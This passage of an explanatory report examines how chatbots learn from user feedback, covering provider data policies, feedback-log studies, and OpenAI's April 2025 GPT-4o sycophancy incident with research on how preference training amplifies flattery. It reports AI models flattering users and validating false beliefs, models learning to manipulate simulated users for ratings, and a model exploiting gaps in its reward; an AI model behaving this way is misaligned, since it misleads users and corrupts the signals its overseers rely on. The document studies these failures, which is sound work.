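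Conversely, a model could get a higher score by steering people towards easy requests, without improving at any of them. An A/B test may also miss a real improvement at first if people have learned from the old model not to ask for certain things. Li recommends that companies report what people asked for and how the model did on each type of task, along with the overall score.

Li's numbers are invented, and no company has shown that its tests went wrong in this way. But outsiders would struggle to find out, since Cursor, Baidu and Taobao mostly publish overall averages. These companies also choose which experiments to write about, and they are unlikely to publish a blog post about an update that annoyed users and was not rolled out further.

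### What users agree to

Large providers let people keep ordinary conversations out of training, but feedback comes under different rules.

OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but users can turn it off in the settings, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out applies only to new conversations. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

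Google uses chats with Gemini to train its models while a setting called Keep Activity is on. With the setting off, it uses new chats for training only if the user submits feedback. When a user does, Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them. Trained staff review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Even with the setting off, Google can still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

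In 2025, Anthropic changed its policy on training with users' chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 or soon afterwards to continue using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change less favourably. Previously, Anthropic trained on chats only if users had enabled this, but now it may do so unless they disable it. The company keeps the data for five years if a user allows training and 30 days if not. The July 2026 summary in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that users still have the choice.

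| Provider | Training on ordinary chats | What the provider may use after a vote, even if the user has refused training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the user opts out | The whole conversation |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | The last 24 hours of chats |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, unless the user turns it off | The whole conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years |

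Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company removes the link to the user's identity before it uses the feedback. Even so, a conversation about medicines may contain a diagnosis, a dose and a relative's name, and someone who has turned training off could still send the company all of this by clicking thumbs-down. People who know this may decide not to rate their most sensitive conversations, and developers would then get the least feedback on important answers.

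Business customers get stronger protection. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default, and Anthropic's consumer rules don't apply to its commercial services.

All these choices concern a person's own data. None of them lets her choose whether other people's feedback shapes the answers she gets.

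## Conversation logs: how much user feedback can teach

Companies such as Cursor and Baidu can see how huge numbers of people react to their systems, but outside researchers mostly rely on a few public collections of chatbot conversations. In these logs, people thank the chatbot, complain, correct it and ask again. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from this feedback.

### Where the conversations come from

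For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. They gathered a million conversations, along with each user's country and state. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) adds that the collection ran from April 2023 to May 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so the users probably knew more about AI than most people.

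*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents another million conversations from two websites where people could try 25 language models. Many of these people came to test the models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that such sessions often open with adversarial or explicit prompts. WildChat is closer to everyday use and has longer conversations.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) combines open collections like these and introduces a browser extension that lets volunteers contribute their own chats. Volunteers can rate their chats and delete private ones before anything leaves their computer.

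In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), the same three researchers proposed the five types of feedback that Liu and colleagues later used. Suppose someone has asked a chatbot for a timetable for her two medicines. These invented replies show the five types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, that's just what I needed." |
| Rephrasing the request | "Write out, hour by hour, when I take each tablet." |
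| Pointing out an error without a correction | "That timetable is wrong." |
| Pointing out an error with a correction | "No, I take the white tablet twice a day, not once." |
| Asking for clarification | "Does 'morning' mean before or after breakfast?" |

A later version of the scheme also counts "Are you sure?" as asking for clarification.

### Frequent but noisy

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare. These shares exclude users who got a good answer at once and left. Earlier researchers had labelled the LMSYS conversations because they contained feedback, so their shares are probably too high as well.

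For larger samples, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Some of the noise in the results below may therefore come from the detector rather than the users.

Praise was a risky signal to learn from. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read examples and found people praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that drew praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to push it further. In WildChat, however, the prompts that drew praise were also the best written. Complaints seemed safer to learn from. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere,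 so people were mostly complaining about poor answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore tried to train models on the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that users had complained about, giving it either the original question alone or the question and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to answer the original questions with these replacements. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat.

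| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised answers up, criticised answers down (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

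Using the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the complex ones, though with LMSYS data it helped only Vicuna on the short questions. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no feedback.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already specify what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the questions' instructions less closely. The way they built the training data makes this plausible. For example, if someone asks for a timetable and then says she wants it as a poem, the model learns to answer the original request with a poem.

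### Is the grading at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that user feedback looks useless only because LLM judges fail to recognise the improvements it brings.

They took 1,000 examples of critical feedback from ShareLM conversations and had two models revise the criticised answers, once with the feedback and once without. An automatic grader, which saw the feedback, decided whether each revision had resolved the user's complaint. The larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) resolved 89% of the complaints with feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller one (Qwen3-8B) resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

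An LLM judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For the larger model, it preferred the uninformed revision in 55% of cases and the informed one in 33%. Even when only the informed revision had resolved the complaint, the judge chose it in just 34% of those cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

These figures favor feedback, because the grader checked whether the revision did what the user had asked. If the user was mistaken, a revision that repeated the mistake could still count as a success, even though a judge that picked the other revision would be right.

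The grader may also be unreliable on real conversations. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, their agreement with it was 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the sample had only 63 cases, and kappa can be low simply because most cases get the same label. If the people and the grader had each labeled 89% of cases "resolved", a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 85% of the time.

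Even that error rate would matter for the 34% figure, which comes from the 215 cases where the grader passed only the informed revision. If the grader had wrongly failed the other revision in 80 of those cases, more than a third would contain no real difference for the judge to detect.

A second experiment avoids much of this problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and generated feedback to match. In one answer, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. The feedback was correct by design, and people's agreement with the grader was much higher (0.81). Feedback raised the larger model's repair rate from 86% to 96%. The judge chose the revision made with feedback 55% of the time when only that revision had repaired the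 error.

The same judge had almost always preferred the original answer to the damaged one when the damage was the only difference. It did worse when the revisions also differed in style and structure, but those cases also involved errors that the larger model had missed on its own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether models are worse at judging errors they can't fix on their own. Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the error unaided and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback.

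Less detailed feedback helped less. In a smaller test, telling the larger model only that its answer was wrong raised its repair rate by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for an explanation of how to fix it. A thumbs-down also gives no explanation of how to fix the answer.

The experiments with planted errors are good evidence that LLM judges undervalue some corrections. But they don't overturn Liu's result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. They showed that feedback helps a model repair the answer it refers to, and they only expect the benefit to extend to training. GPT-4 may have had the same bias when it graded WildBench, but the bias would have to be very large to explain Mistral's drop from 51.7 to 31.8. When Liu's grader, a reward model, was given the feedback, it rated the informed answers about the same as the others (48% to 52%), so hiding the feedback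 explains at most part of the dispute.

### Corrections that belong to one person

The two studies also used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of what they collected. Liu and colleagues didn't filter theirs in this way. If about half of it was personal, that could explain much of the harm from training on it.

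Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The second recipe is better for her, but a model trained to give it in response to the first request would give a vegan recipe to everyone who asked for pasta. The researchers had a language model sort the feedback into general (factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing crucial information) and individual (matters of taste or personal circumstances). A person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them.

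Some feedback doesn't fit either group. "Make it shorter" counts as personal under this rule, but if most people say it, the answers are too long. Or suppose the woman with two medicines tells the chatbot that its advice is wrong for her because she has kidney disease. Her condition concerns only her, and belongs in the notes the chatbot keeps about her, if anywhere. But the general lesson is that the chatbot should have asked about kidney disease before it answered. A filter that discards her message loses this lesson, and training the chatbot to copy the corrected answer teaches it to give people with healthy kidneys advice meant for her.

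### Learning from the next message

Newer methods try to learn from whatever the user says next, without sorting it into types. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that a model can often identify its mistake once the user has replied. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to "Is water wet?" The model says yes, but adds that water is wet, and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

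The method goes back to the model's first answer and calculates the probability of each token twice, once from the original conversation and once with the user's reply added to the prompt. The training signal for token *i* is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's reply, *y* is the model's answer and π is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the probability of adding the unwanted words falls from 60% to 6% once the model has the complaint. The signal is then log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes those words less likely next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

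Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that favours conversations containing feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five of their main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an LLM judge, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming questions (9.0% to 7.8%). When they trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on following instructions, and it also did slightly worse on the hard questions. Choosing conversations with clear feedback therefore seems to matter, even for a method that doesn't need labels.

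The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, an LLM judge preferred the adapted model's answers over 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted again. Real people are less consistent than this simulated user. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and some of the praise in LMSYS would steer it that way.

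In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin and colleagues train models on users' comments combined with their longer conversation histories. They report better results for individual users than strong baselines, and gains on reasoning and other tasks. They trained on a fixed set of conversations but expect "major gains" from a model that keeps learning from its users while deployed.

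### Watching people read

Users' reading behaviour could indicate which answers they prefer even when they give no feedback. Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse and eye movements of paid online workers who questioned language models about Wikipedia topics, then tried to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. A reward model that used only the text was right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while one that also used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. Workers tended to prefer the answers they read further into and spent longer on.

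Chang and colleagues then used these predictions to train eight small models, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the models' answers from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.35 with the mouse data but no eye tracking, by 0.19 with both, and by 0.12 with text alone. Training on the workers' own stated preferences raised it by only 0.11, but this comparison favors the predictions, because only they came with confidence levels that the training method could use.

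Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, because people have to scroll to read them. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and ask three questions, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Someone at home might linger over an answer because it's confusing, or leave the mouse still while making tea. People type complaints deliberately, but few expect a company to learn from how they scroll. Chang and colleagues worry that their results will encourage companies to track users without consent.

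### Thanked for a failure

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran simulations covering up to a year to study a difficulty with Jin's hope for continuous learning. A very small language model did 30 tasks a day, mostly in a simulated online shop, and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran the experiment 127 times, varying the judge.

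When feedback came from the true outcome, the model's score on held-out shopping tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it came from the model's own judgments, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to classify the user's reaction. In one experiment the simulated users behaved more like real people, and some thanked the assistant warmly for trying, then gave up and left. The model misclassified some of these thanks as approval. Three of the five runs trained on such failures on the first night, and their scores were between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered.

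A stricter reader, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, did better, with four of its five runs scoring between 53 and 60 on day 14. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when attempts were judged by their true outcome. By day 60 these four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were wrong, and Kongsilp doesn't know what caused the drop.

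The strict reader failed in a different way on customer-service tasks, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the work. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly classified the thanks as sincere. Of the conversations it accepted, 80% were failures, and after training, the larger of two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered that model's overall score, to 13%, so the customers' mistakes don't explain the whole decline.

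All the users in this study were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers himself. In the shop, the model mainly learned to complete a purchase, and a few bad lessons may destroy such a simple habit more easily than they would a large model's broader skills. The customer-service problem is harder to dismiss, because a user's reaction can't show what the user didn't know. Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions, such as returned goods or cancelled bookings, but a chatbot may never receive data on what happened to someone who followed its medical advice.

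### Who stays silent

Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their votes can be misleading if satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at different rates. Suppose 1,000 people get the same answer and 900 of them are happy with it. If 1% of the happy users and 10% of the unhappy ones vote, the company receives more thumbs-down (ten) than thumbs-up (nine).

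Written feedback comes from more of the people who continue a conversation, and *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* finds more of it in newer logs. But when a user leaves after one answer, the log looks the same whether they were satisfied, gave up, or believed something false.

Researchers can't easily use conversation logs to follow people over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) cleaned a newer release of WildChat, leaving about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million scrambled IP addresses, so more than 60% of the addresses must appear only once. A family may also share one address and a phone may use several, so an address doesn't reliably identify one person. The release also has huge unexplained spikes in traffic, so the paper's analysis stops at September 2024.

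Researchers narrow the group further when they choose what to analyse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only English conversations in 2026 because their annotators had to read them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) also kept only the English conversations in WildChat, 478,498 of about 1.04 million, and then dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify. These choices are sensible for studying ordinary use. But people who write in other languages or struggle to say clearly what they want may be among those a chatbot serves worst, and a model trained on the remaining conversations would learn little from their complaints.

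## A documented failure: the ChatGPT update of April 2025 and tests of its cause

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days and published two accounts of what had happened, in which it named users' votes as one likely cause.

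### What the update combined

OpenAI's fuller account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May 2025. When OpenAI updates GPT-4o, staff often test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight it gives each one.

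The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that votes sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

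OpenAI calls this an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". The post doesn't estimate how much each change contributed, and it doesn't report the obvious test, which would have been to retrain the model without the votes. The claim that ChatGPT became sycophantic because OpenAI trained it on likes therefore goes further than OpenAI does. OpenAI's shorter post from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes more of the problem to short-term feedback. It also mentions that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, which could be a separate cause.

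### How a second reward tips the balance

Suppose someone shows a chatbot her business plan and asks what it thinks. A candid answer points out that she has forgotten to budget for rent, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval. The flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are

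$$\text{candid}=0.8(1-w)+0.5w=0.8-0.3w$$
$$\text{flattering}=0.6(1-w)+0.9w=0.6+0.3w$$

They are equal when *w* is one third, and above that the flattering answer wins.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Two teams each propose a new signal that happens to favour agreeable answers, and each signal takes 20% of the weight. When either team tests its change alone, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher than the flattering one. When the company combines the two changes, the main reward keeps only 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher.

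### Why the tests did not stop the release

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the release process did not yet include their work. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than problems such as ChatGPT fueling a user's anger.

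OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company looks at votes, side-by-side preferences and usage in such tests. These measures resemble the signals the company had trained on, as in Cursor's tests of Composer, and a model that flatters people should do well on them.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in this model. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

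The post is better evidence about this decision than about the cause of the sycophancy. A company knows what its testers told it and what it chose to do, but it can't find out why a model's behaviour changed just by reviewing the process.

Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The change took effect quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

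OpenAI then promised to change its release process. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, would become grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B test results were good. The company would give more weight to hands-on testing and test specifically for sycophancy. It had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so it also promised to tell people about small updates and their known limitations. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model early and comment on it. This may add little if the company mainly asks the volunteers whether they like the model, since the A/B test had already measured that.

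### When training amplifies agreement

Researchers had suspected a link between approval and sycophancy before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs when truthfulness and other qualities were equal. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

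Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training has this effect. They consider questions in which the user holds a false belief. Before the training, a model would agree with the user some of the time and correct her the rest of the time. In an idealised form, training then changes the probability π of each answer *y* according to its reward *r*:

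$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where β is the strength of the training. Take the two answers about the business plan, and suppose that the model would originally give each of them half the time and that β is 5. If only the main reward counts, training cuts the flattering answer's share from 50% to 27%. If approval has 20% of the weight, the share falls only to 40%, and at 40% of the weight it rises to 55%. So adding approval makes flattery more common well before the flattering answer has the higher score.

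Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy grows if, among the answers the model would already give, those that agree with a user's false belief get more reward on average than those that correct it. This is an ordinary average when training is gentle, but strong training gives the highest rewards much more weight, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can be enough. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, training has little to amplify.

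They then trace the reward back to the people who compare answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter here, and both the direction and the strength of the preference count. For example, 55% of raters might prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs, but only 5% in a tenth pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, the nine narrow wins add 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total, and the one heavy loss subtracts 2.9, so the reward would on balance favour correction.

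To see how common the condition is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score in roughly 30–40% of cases. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased in those cases and decreased in the rest. A reward model's overall effect on sycophancy therefore depends on what people ask.

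### What raters prefer

Researchers at Meta recently reported more reassuring evidence on whether raters favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (14 October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues had a language model grade how strongly each answer in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People who checked a sample of the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement accepted about 92% of them.

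| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are small, and they are often largest where agreement is appropriate. For correct factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But the datasets differ sharply on moral claims that the grader judged invalid, such as the claim that it was fine to read a friend's diary. For these claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred answers that pushed back.

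Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. That is fair, but a small preference can still have a large effect because training amplifies it. Without the ties, raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. With the training strength from the invented example, that gap would raise the more agreeable answer's share from 50% to about 85%. The Meta researchers also acknowledge that a model trained on a dataset full of correct claims may learn that agreeing with users is rewarded, even if raters had good reasons to prefer agreement. They didn't train any models on these datasets to test this.

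The comparisons also differ from the votes OpenAI used, which came from people judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such votes produce more sycophancy than ratings by strangers, because someone who asks a question based on a misconception is likely to prefer the answer that repeats it. The results for moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, fit the conjecture but don't establish it, because the three datasets differ in many other ways.

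Anthropic has examined votes of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with its chatbot Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude agreed that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote all of the user's messages to a romantic interest, which the user apparently sent unchanged. The researchers used software that summarises conversations without showing them to staff.

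In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is the most direct evidence here that users' votes can favour harmful answers.

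It also suggests that, as in Kongsilp's simulations, votes can warn of a problem only if users know about it. People who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it ("it wasn't me") gave fewer thumbs-up than average. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave more than average, and most of them showed no regret.

These figures don't prove that people liked the harmful part. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and someone who asks for a ready-made message and gets a good one has an obvious reason to be pleased. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

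Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit problematic answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as likely to be problematic as the average answer. This is better than one would expect from raw votes, but a developer couldn't rely on this model to discourage such answers either.

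### Effects on users

People may enjoy flattery without being harmed by it, and most tests of sycophancy can't show whether it harms them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, complained that none of the measurements they reviewed captured how people perceive sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, have since run three experiments with 2,405 Americans, published in *Science*.

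Cheng and colleagues first measured how sycophantic 11 widely used models were. On posts from a Reddit community that had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Overall, they report that the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. This probably means 49 percentage points, because the paper's charts label each model with its difference from the human rate. On general advice questions, people affirmed the user in 39% of cases and the models' rate was "48% higher", which would be 87% if the difference is in percentage points but only 58% if it is proportional.

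In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people would blame them, then read either a flattering or a candid reply. In the third experiment, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got flattering replies with those who got candid ones.

| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
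|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference, so labelling replies as AI-written would probably not protect anyone. The flattering replies seem to have worked partly by giving less attention to the other person in the conflict. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view.

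Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality in the two experiments the preprint covers. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company comparing the two models in an A/B test would probably have kept the flattering one.

The effects were much smaller in the live chat than in the imagined conflicts, and the live chat is the better guide to real use. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. Every participant got either flattery or candour, so some of the difference may have arisen because candid replies made people feel worse about themselves, rather than because flattery made them feel better. The chatbot also gets only one side of a quarrel, and people who are in the right need to be told so.

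### Flattery without votes

Training can make a model sycophantic even without user feedback, so ignoring votes would not necessarily have solved OpenAI's problem. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) showed this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, kept the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the result.

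On factual and medical questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference grew to 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It also grew when the user expressed sadness. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on a cold style instead, their reliability stayed about the same or improved, so the warmth seems to be responsible. This matters for the April update because OpenAI had been adjusting ChatGPT's personality, and its testers were bothered by the tone.

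LLM judges can introduce sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention agreement, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained one small model on instructions that favoured the value and another on instructions that favoured its opposite. The models trained for the nice-sounding values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and the others in 36.9%. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

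Their largest effect came from information about the user. They gave 14 models test messages from invented people, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose for every model, though by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The effect was weaker when a long stretch of other conversation separated the profile from the message.

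This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory, which gives a model similar notes. The invented profiles were probably more complete than the scattered facts a real chatbot remembers, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller. But the effect requires no training. If ChatGPT remembers that a user distrusts doctors, that note could make its next medical answer more agreeable even if nobody has ever given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

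### Remedies and their cost

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. In the business plan example with 40% of the weight on approval, the penalty would be 0.04, which cancels the flattering answer's lead in reward. That answer would then keep its original share of 50%, whereas training on the main reward alone would have cut it to 27%.

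The penalty also requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief during training. Answers often agree by leaving things out, and a model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes, as Composer exploited gaps in its reward. Shapira and colleagues haven't tried their exact penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal.

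A developer can also improve the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking that comparisons don't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. Replacing raters with an LLM judge is less promising unless someone reads the judge's instructions carefully.

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it may not help with false beliefs, since most of the Claude users who had adopted one were still content with it. OpenAI also promised more personalisation, including a choice of personalities. Users could then ask for a blunter chatbot, but the Meta results suggest that developers should be careful about what other information about users they give a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a question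 calls for factual correction.

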